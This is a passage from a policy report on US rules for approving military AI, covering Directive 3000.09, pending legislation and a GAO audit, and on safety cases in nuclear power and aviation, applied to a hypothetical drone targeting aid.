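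The defence secretary had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention the senior review, so the secretary could keep it, narrow it or abolish it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. These definitions determine which weapons senior officials review.

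The same deadline applied to a classified annex and to a general policy for governing AI in national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those systems, and the White House budget director were to issue the policy. It was to match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate. Each agency was then to bring its own rules into line with the policy and review them yearly.

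The department had published no updated directive by 9 December 2026, more than three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without releasing it, but the 2023 text is the only one that outsiders can examine. It is also unclear whether the general policy exists yet. That policy matters most for software outside Directive 3000.09, because the 2024 framework that the administration rescinded in June had covered some of it. If nothing has replaced the framework, an agency that wants to use such software must rely on its own older rules.

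### The Coons-Reed bill

The department wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite or waive it, but a statute would be harder to change. On 8 June 2026, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. It would put much of the review into law and extend it from weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities". The bill's opening policy is to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight.

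The bill sorts systems into two levels. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk is moderate or high. An AI capability that is not a weapon is Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the capability's mission. The launcher aid would probably be Level 2, because an army that relies on it could not find launchers if it failed. The test for non-weapons does not cover the death of a lorry driver, although the bill introduces the levels as a way to reduce risks to life, including civilian lives.

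The levels also make little difference, because systems at both levels need the same checks. The main extra requirement is a privacy assessment for AI capabilities at Level 2. The scheme would have been more useful if it had required more evidence, or approval from someone more senior, for systems whose errors could kill someone.

The research under secretary would verify each system before prototyping or formal development, using checks similar to those in the directive. Before fielding, the same official would consult the vice chairman and verify human judgement, safety and security, an updated legal review and a monitoring plan. The policy under secretary, who receives every request under the directive, would not take part in the decision. This would concentrate approval in the official who leads the department's research and, since August 2025, has also supervised the office that promotes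 AI across the department. The bill separately requires DOT&E to ensure realistic testing, which would provide a partial check if the reduced office had enough staff.

Each verification would last three years. Weapons that the department had approved or exempted under Directive 3000.09 would also need verification, as if they had never entered service. The research under secretary could temporarily waive the updated legal review for a system deployed in a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. The draft allows such a waiver "for longer than one year" without setting a maximum, which may be a drafting mistake.

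The exceptions are wider than the directive's in one respect, because they would cover any operator-supervised weapon that intercepts sudden or massed attacks by equipment, even if it did not defend a crewed base or vehicle. Another exception would cover weapons that no person monitors continuously, but only if the defence secretary first reviewed the weapon and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then notify the defence committees in Congress, any of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The review requirement is one of the few American rules that make officials compare an autonomous weapon with the alternatives.

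The launcher aid's position is also unclear under the bill. It looks like an AI capability that supports the use of force, but the bill's exceptions repeat the directive's exclusion of systems "that are not weapon systems", which could arguably apply to it.

### The 2027 defence authorisation act

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, with the Republican majority's agreement. Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the existing review into law. It would also require every covered system to allow human supervision and intervention, include fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Some of this comes from a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, which aimed to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen.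 Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The House Armed Services Committee's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dealt with decision support more directly. It would have ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The revised policies would set risk-based requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation". The launcher aid clearly recommends targets, so the army could no longer avoid the rules by saying that the aid is not a weapon.

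The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the text authorises $1.141 trillion. The bill had not become law by 9 December. The provisions on autonomy described above come from the May and June drafts, and negotiators may have changed or dropped them.

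An earlier act, the 2026 defence authorisation act, already requires some assessment of software that is not a weapon. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it orders a Pentagon team to write a standard assessment framework for AI models by June 2027, along with procedures for approving their uses. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. If only 200 analysts used the launcher aid, the army would not have to assess it by that deadline, even though the aid's mistakes could kill people.

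### What auditors found in practice

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's auditor, GAO, examines how the Pentagon applies its AI principles. The department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". Senior approval of weapons is a separate process, but Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to follow the same principles. The department set out six tenets for Responsible AI in 2021 and divided the work into 64 tasks a year later. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

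The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one use. For four of the ten uses, respondents said none of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. For three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output.

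These answers do not give a failure rate for the whole department, because the auditors selected the cases. Even a random sample of ten with four failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A system without matching requirements may also have good safety requirements under another name. The uncertainty over monitoring is harder to excuse, because the people who answered for a system should know whether someone will check its output, and an approval that depends on monitoring has little value if nobody is assigned to do it.

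Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of the GAO audit, reports that the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. During the gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning how others handled Responsible AI while setting up its own system. The council has since met again, but GAO found that it still had no charter setting out its members' roles.

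The central office was also understaffed, with only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and meeting schedule and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which implies that the auditors do not expect the department's agreement to be enough.

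### The case for faster approval

Delay can also kill people. If the launcher aid works, then while officials review it, launchers it would have found can fire on troops or towns. By the time they approve a program trained on last year's launchers, the opponent may have repainted them, and the supplier may have released a better version that needs its own approval. Meanwhile, soldiers may have to keep using an older, less accurate weapon.

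The Pentagon's leaders have made this argument forcefully. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Small drones are the clearest case, since cheap attack drones change faster than the normal purchasing process can keep up with. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of related guidance followed in November. It aims to shorten the process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones.

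Invented figures show how strong the argument for skipping a review can be. Suppose the launcher aid would prevent one death a week, and a full review takes six months. During the review, 26 people would die whom the aid would have saved. By the engineers' estimate, the army's 50 drones would contribute to five wrongful strikes in the same period. If each strike kills one driver and all deaths count equally, the army should skip the review, which would save a net 21 lives.

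But the engineers assumed that analysts would be rested. If tired analysts let ten times as many wrong boxes through, the army should expect 50 wrongful strikes in six months, and using the aid would cause 24 more deaths than it prevents. The decision therefore depends on how often analysts reject a wrong box, which the army cannot know until someone has measured it. Skipping the review would also skip the check that this measurement has been made. An army also should not simply add these deaths together, because the law of war protects civilians in a way that it does not protect soldiers.

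Testing can also speed up adoption. The Pentagon argues for Responsible AI on the grounds that soldiers adopt a system sooner if they trust it, and a fatal error in the first month could make them switch it off. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, an appeal by the Center for American Progress think tank to the negotiators of the 2027 act, favours firm legal limits to protect safety, ethics and compliance with the law. Neither side can show how much delay senior reviews cause, because there are no published figures on how long they take. The delay may come mostly from contracts, security checks and faults that need repair.

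The best compromise is a quick approval with narrow limits. The army could use the launcher aid on five drones for a month over open country and allow a strike only if radar also confirmed the launcher. Testers would count how often the radar contradicted a box that an analyst had accepted. Troops would get some of the benefit immediately, and the army would get this missing figure with much less risk to lorry drivers. This would not work for some weapons, such as an interceptor that has to react in two seconds. It cannot wait for a second sensor, and a month without a large attack would reveal little about how it performs in one.

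### What should reopen an approval

Under Directive 3000.09, an approval does not expire. A weapon needs a new senior review only if it or its intended use changes so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The relevant changes are to the algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. Smaller software changes need testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive does not define how large a change must be to require a new review.

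Updates are the most frequent reason to reassess a system. A supplier that releases a version every two months will release 18 during the three years that a Coons-Reed verification is valid. The bill would also treat any "substantially similar" variant of a verified system as verified. If each version differs only slightly from the one before, all 18 could count as verified, even though the last may have little in common with the first. Testers can prevent this by comparing every new version with the one they fully tested.

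Moving a system to a new theatre may matter more than updating its software. The launcher aid's boxes become far less reliable when it moves from the front line to a motorway, and a rule that required review only after software changes would not cover this. Under the directive, a new environment can be a reason for review, but only for weapons that have already been through senior review. For the launcher aid, the official who accepted the risk should write the approved region, season and expected share of launchers into the approval, so that a commander who wants to use the aid elsewhere has to ask first.

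New tasks are harder to notice because they often begin informally. Analysts might start using the launcher aid to look for artillery, find that it works quite well and tell their colleagues. Nobody has approved this use or measured its errors. The simplest safeguard is for the army to have the supplier stop the aid from drawing boxes around anything except the approved types of launcher.

An incident can show that the original approval was wrong even if nothing has changed since. The directive does not list incidents among the reasons for a new senior review, although it requires monitoring and the ability to correct unwanted behaviour quickly. The army should investigate every wrongful strike, but a single strike does not necessarily disprove the estimate on which the approval was based. The engineers estimated ten wrongful strikes a year across all 50 drones, or 0.83 a month. If the strikes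 are independent, the chance of at least four in a given month is about 1%. Four in a month would therefore be strong evidence that the true rate is higher, and the army should suspend the aid until it knows why.

That threshold works only if the army learns about its mistakes. If it discovers one wrongful strike in four, it will have recorded only one, on average, after four have happened. It should therefore also watch for warning signs that are easier to count, such as boxes that analysts accept even though they conflict with radar data. Some incidents should suspend the approval at once. For example, if the aid starts boxing ambulances and no engineer had listed that hazard, the officials who accepted the risk had no estimate for it.

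An expiry date requires the people who want to keep using a system to show that it still works, even if nobody has noticed a change. Otherwise, someone has to spot a problem and persuade a busy official to reopen the file. Three years is too long for the launcher aid, because the opponent can repaint its launchers in a week. A missile-defence radar whose software rarely changes could keep its approval for longer. The official who signs the approval could set the date according to how quickly the system and its opponent change, for example six months for the aid. If the approval expires during a war before the new tests are finished, the army will probably ask for an extension, and whoever grants it should record the reason and set another date.

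## How safety cases work in nuclear power, aviation and nuclear weapons

An official who approves a military AI system may receive a hazard list, test results and a legal opinion, and must judge whether together they justify using it. In British nuclear power, offshore oil and military aviation, the operator has to write that justification as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. These industries have used safety cases for decades, and one of their worst failures is unusually well documented.

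### The parts of a safety case

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an infusion pump, which gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context given with the claim defines "the pump" as one particular design, "routine use" as the use described in the treatment guidelines, and "adequately safe" as meaning that the makers have reduced the risk from every known hazard as far as is reasonably practicable.

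The pump has three known hazards for the patient: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Its makers argue that the pump is adequately safe if they have dealt with all three. They make a smaller claim about each hazard and keep dividing it until they can support every part with evidence.

Suppose the pump's makers claim that it cannot give an overdose because a valve limits the flow, and offer as evidence 500 bench tests in which the valve held. A hospital's report of an overdose through a working valve would directly contradict the claim, which Hawkins calls a rebuttal. If the makers had tested only new valves, although hospitals use them for ten years, the claim might still be true, but the tests would no longer support it. Hawkins calls this undercutting. A good safety case records and answers both kinds of doubt.

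Hawkins also recommends keeping the argument about hazards separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the competence of the laboratory. When a safety case mixes the two, readers struggle to find the hazards.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the current British guide for military aircraft, compares someone writing a safety case to a defence lawyer. The lawyer has to explain why the documents support the client, because a jury will not acquit someone just because the documents exist. But nobody should presume an aircraft safe in the way a court presumes a defendant innocent.

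### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law, based on an act of 1974, requires organisations to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024) explains how military programmes should do this. Programmes normally start with recognised good practice, meaning the precautions the safety regulator would expect for similar equipment in similar circumstances. If the value of a further precaution is unclear, they compare the reduction in risk with the money, time and military usefulness they would give up. They must take the precaution unless this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

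The word "grossly" makes the ALARP test stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a fire-suppression system for a fleet costs £3 million and would probably prevent one death, a benefit the ministry's economists value at £2 million. An ordinary comparison would reject the system. Under ALARP the programme would probably have to fit it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the system cost £200 million, the programme could refuse. The law does not set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

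A programme may take every practicable precaution and still leave a risk that society would not accept, so the ministry requires a separate judgement on whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If a programme cannot both meet a legal standard and deliver the military capability, it can apply for an exemption as a last resort.

The American risk matrix mainly determines who may accept a risk. To satisfy ALARP, a programme must also show that reducing the risk further would not be worth the cost, so even a small risk can fail if there is a cheap way to reduce it.

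### Arguments instead of checklists

Before 1974, each British industry had its own workplace safety rules. Officials usually wrote these rules after accidents and prescribed a specific solution to each known danger, but the rules could not keep up with new technology. Under the approach that replaced them, the regulator sets goals, and the operator chooses how to meet those goals and must show that it has done so.

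An inspector using a fixed list can see whether a fire extinguisher is in place, and two inspectors will usually agree. However, the list covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, and often gives no reasons for its items. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, the main novelty of a safety case is its explicit argument, which engineers can fit to an unusual system or a new technique. But the inspector then needs enough skill to recognise a bad argument.

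The nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases. In 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the industry's adoption of safety cases in 1965 as a response to that fire. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 set up a licensing system that required operators to produce safety cases at every phase.

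The offshore oil industry followed after a worse disaster, the explosion and fires that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. An inspector checking the pump and valve against technical requirements might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from poor communication between shifts.

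Cullen's recommendations led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992. The operator of each installation could not operate it until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Cullen thought that the people who would suffer from a failure should organise safety themselves. In his view, the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities" through the safety case, and then keeps discussing it with the regulator. Britain's railways also adopted the method, as did managers of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Safety cases became compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

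### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and had just refuelled from a tanker aircraft when a fire broke out in a compartment in the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board.

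The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in the compartment, where a hot-air duct ignited it. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

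The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. In that case, the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the danger.

XV230 had a safety case. The defence company BAE Systems wrote most of it, a Ministry of Defence project team completed it, and QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Several statements in the safety case were wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual explains:

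| Statement in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such equipment |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

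The false statement about fire equipment was especially harmful because a reader who believed it had little reason to look further into the risk of fire.

BAE Systems had also left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these, H73, was the risk of fire from the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that at meetings in 2004 the company implied that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later graded H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

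Aircrew and mechanics could have corrected several of the errors, but few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, knew that the safety case existed. The complete version was available only on one computer at a BAE Systems site. Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He thought a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a warning.

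Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases and lists a dozen in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents in obscure language and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that the documents followed the right process, but not that their content was true. He had recommended shorter documents, written within the armed forces with a major role for front-line staff. He also wanted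 to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

### What British military aviation changed

After the review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. It belongs to the ministry but is separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. The authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* requires a safety case for every aircraft that is on the military register or about to join it.

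For an aircraft in RAF service, a senior commander now owns the safety case and is personally accountable for the risk to life. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own it. The Ministry of Defence's arrangement has the advantage that nobody both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry also considered and rejected "risk cases".

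The commander has to show that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its crews operate it safely. One supporting claim might be that the crews are competent, with training records, logbooks and check flights as evidence. If the yearly flying budget contains too few hours for crews to practise the skills they need, that claim fails even though the aircraft has not changed. Two commands that fly the same type of aircraft in different conditions each need their own safety case.

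Work on the safety case starts before the ministry chooses a design, when changes are still cheap. Test flights need a separate safety case, because specialist crews fly an unproven aircraft under tight controls. The Military Aviation Authority changed its rules in 2022 so that someone independent must check the safety case before the aircraft enters service, and the operator must confirm it every year. The regulator provides no template because people might fill one in without thinking.

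These rules address most of Haddon-Cave's criticisms, but according to the manual, the regulator's audits later found similar problems. People still understood safety cases poorly, and too many safety cases were collections of evidence with no argument to connect them. In response, the regulator commissioned a study, which was published in October 2016, seven years after Haddon-Cave's review.

### One in a billion flight hours

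In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part of the work. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also set out numerical targets in their guidance on large aircraft, which require failures with worse effects to be rarer.

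The effect also determines how strictly developers must check the software involved. They follow DO-178C, an industry standard that lists objectives for each software level. The number of objectives in the table comes from a lecture by the computer scientist John Rushby (2017).

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
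|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | No calculation required | D | 26 | 5 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators did not want new designs to be worse than this. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate equally among them, which allows each failure once per billion hours.

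No manufacturer can demonstrate such a low failure rate by testing alone. It would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to have 95% confidence in that rate. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take more than 340 years to complete those hours, and any significant change to the design could mean starting again.

Engineers instead calculate the rate from parts they can test. If a computer fails once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft has three, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion, provided the failures are independent. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables all three at once, such as a flood in the equipment bay, the chance rises to about one in a million, a thousand times the limit. Showing that the failures are independent therefore matters more than measuring the reliability of each computer.

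Software is a particular problem because identical copies contain identical mistakes. Aviation engineers usually rely on the DO-178C objectives rather than giving software a failure rate. One objective is that each high-level requirement should be accurate and unambiguous. Rushby (2016) reported that no aircraft incident had resulted from programmers implementing the requirements wrongly, but several had resulted from faults in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software behaved as its requirements specified, but those requirements let a single faulty sensor trigger commands that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

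DO-178C resembles the fixed lists that safety cases replaced elsewhere, and its good record is a serious argument for such lists. However, Rushby admits in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* that "we don't really know why DO-178C works", so it is hard to predict whether it will work as well for more autonomous aircraft or for software developed by new methods.

### Public limits for secret weapons

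Nuclear weapons also have extremely low limits that nobody can verify by testing alone. Engineers cannot crash thousands of live weapons to see whether any explode, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test since 1992. It nevertheless publishes its limits on accidental detonation, although the designs are secret. A general guide is the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020), an unofficial overview that is not itself binding. The US Department of Defense gives these criteria for all US nuclear weapons:

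- In normal conditions, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident such as a plane crash, fire or lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive inside the weapon goes off at one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

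The first two limits apply only before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. They do not cover the risk that a leader orders a launch because of a false warning. A separate US Department of Defense standard covers deliberate but unauthorised use. It calls for "positive measures" to prevent such use but sets no numerical limit.

For a stockpile of 4,000 weapons, the first limit means a chance of at most four in a million that any of them will detonate accidentally in normal conditions during its lifetime. The historical record cannot confirm probabilities this small. Weaver's *One in a Million Given the Accident* notes that no nuclear weapon has detonated accidentally, despite many accidents and close calls. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Even if all of them had involved complete weapons of today's designs, 32 accidents without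 a nuclear detonation would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a detonation rate above about 9% per accident.

Weapon designers therefore rely on safety features that they can test separately. Barriers isolate the detonators from stray electricity and open only for a signal pattern that lightning or a damaged cable is very unlikely to produce. Designers also choose some essential components that will stop working in a fire before the barriers fail. Engineers can test these parts by burning, crushing or electrifying them, with no nuclear material present. As with the three aircraft computers, the final figure still depends on whether one accident could defeat several protections at once.

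The public can know the limits but not whether a particular weapon meets them. The US Department of Defense says it sets the numerical criteria in documents specific to each weapon, and the Department of Energy implements them. People with access to the secret evidence, such as the panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell that reported in 1990, can still check it against a fixed, published limit. Publication would also make it harder for officials to relax the limit unnoticed.

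An army could do something similar with the launcher aid by publishing the highest rate of wrong boxes it will accept while keeping the test videos secret. An opponent could not learn from the limit alone which decoys work. But opponents, unlike lightning, adapt, so the army would find it harder to show that it still met the limit a year later.

### Criticism of safety cases

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objections, as Hawkins summarises them, are that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, that they often write the safety case after the design is finished, when changes are expensive, and that they may treat the document as the goal.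 The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it, and gives Nimrod as an example.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research which found that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. An independent reviewer can help, but only if they read the documents, which QinetiQ did not do for Nimrod.

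Supporters reply that authors should try to defeat their own argument. In Hawkins's method, authors stop after each step, look for reasons why the claim might be false and change the argument before continuing. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, says the argument should be "indefeasible", meaning able to withstand the doubts that might overturn it. Anyone preparing the Nimrod safety case who doubted that the compartment had fire protection could have checked by looking inside.

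Both sides can use Nimrod as evidence. Leveson can point out that the safety case gave people false confidence. Haddon-Cave, who still called safety cases "invaluable" in his 2017 speech, can point out that a careful one would have saved the aircraft. But a simple rule requiring fire protection wherever fuel can reach a hot duct might also have saved it, without any safety argument. Operators should therefore keep proven rules when they adopt safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's manual requires a military safety case to show, among other things, compliance with regulations.

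It is not known whether safety cases reduce accidents. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, call the evidence for their value poor. It consists largely of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of successful projects that they consider "little more than detailed anecdotes". They found a lack of controlled studies, and few safety cases are public. They add that the same doubt applies to most safety methods, so researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives instead of asking whether they work at all.

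Such a comparison would take a very long time if researchers counted only accidents. Suppose one fleet loses an aircraft every ten years on average, and a similar fleet with safety cases loses one every 20 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 68 losses, which would take the two fleets roughly 450 years. Researchers could learn something much sooner by planting errors in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. This would measure the kind of checking that failed before the loss of XV230, though it would not show whether safety cases prevent accidents.

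## Building a safety case for a military AI system

### What "safe" means for a weapon

The main claim of a safety case is that a system is acceptably safe. For a medical pump or an airliner, it is obvious who should be safe, but armies buy weapons to harm people. A military safety case must therefore begin by specifying whose safety it covers, which effects should be prevented and what the system is being compared with.

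Civilian engineers commonly define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they count any injury or damage as harm. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Managing Inherent Risk* that engineers who followed this definition strictly would have to reduce the harm a weapon does to its target, which would defeat its purpose. They therefore separate harm that nobody intends, harm the weapon is meant to do to an attacker, and harm the attacker will do if not stopped. Their example is a missile battery that defends a populated area. Debris from a successful interception may fall on houses, so this unintended harm belongs in the safety case.

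For the launcher aid, a lorry driver's death is unintended, whereas the army intends the deaths of a launcher's crew, which commanders and lawyers control through the law of war. The people a launcher would kill if the army failed to find it also matter, because without that threat the army would have little reason to put lorry drivers at any risk.

Braun and colleagues admit that harm from an attacker is extremely hard to calculate because it depends on what the attacker will do. An army that wants the aid could make almost any error rate look acceptable by assuming that each launcher would have killed a hundred people. Even an aid with a good overall balance may behave unacceptably in particular conditions. If it regularly marks ambulances as targets, it should not enter service, even if it saves 26 lives in six months.

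The comparison with the alternative needs care as well. Suppose analysts without the aid find enough launchers for ten strikes a month, and one strike in 100 hits a lorry by mistake. With the aid they support 60 strikes a month, and only one in 200 is a mistake. Each strike is twice as safe, but the number of wrongful strikes rises from 1.2 a year to 3.6. The claim should therefore limit both the rate per strike and the total. It might read:

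> In daytime, over open country in the northern theatre, trained analysts who use version 4 of the aid with a radar check will cause no more than four wrongful strikes a year across the fleet of 50 drones. The proportion of their strikes that are wrongful will be no higher than for analysts who search the same video without the aid. The army has taken every further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

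The figure of four is invented. In a real safety case, choosing the figure would mean deciding how many civilian deaths to risk, and the official who accepts that risk should have to defend the decision.

### The argument for the launcher aid

Five smaller claims could support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Could an army support it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the aid boxes at least 80% of launchers and at most 2% of other vehicles | Test video of 100 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles in the theatre | Yes, for one season |
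| Operator judgement: analysts reject at least 98 of every 100 wrong boxes, and radar stops nine in ten of those they accept | Exercises with ordinary analysts working full shifts | Partly |
| Deception: decoys and disguises do not push the error rates past these limits | Red-team trials | Only for known tricks |
| Lost links: if the video, radar or network link fails, the aid stops sending boxes to strike planners and warns the analyst | Deliberate failures in the laboratory and on a test range, and code inspection | Yes |
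| Updates: drones run only an approved version, and testers check each new version before its release | Digital signatures, version records and repeat tests | Yes for the version control, partly for the repeat tests |

The engineers expected ten wrongful strikes a year from the whole fleet. Suppose they assumed that the aid wrongly boxes 1% of other vehicles and that analysts accept 1% of those wrong boxes. The limits in the table are twice as high, at 2% for each, which would give 40 strikes a year. The radar check then stops nine in ten, leaving four. If testers find that one limit does not hold, readers can recalculate the total.

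Recognition is the easiest sub-claim to test. If the aid draws a box around 90 of 100 launchers, its true detection rate is probably between 82% and 95%. If it wrongly does so for ten of 1,000 other vehicles, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1.8%. The launcher result is the most doubtful, because an army can rarely film 100 real enemy launchers and will use replicas for many of the tests. The aid may recognise something that only the replicas have in common, such as fresh paint. The results will also go out of date. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can test well and then fail six months into operational use.

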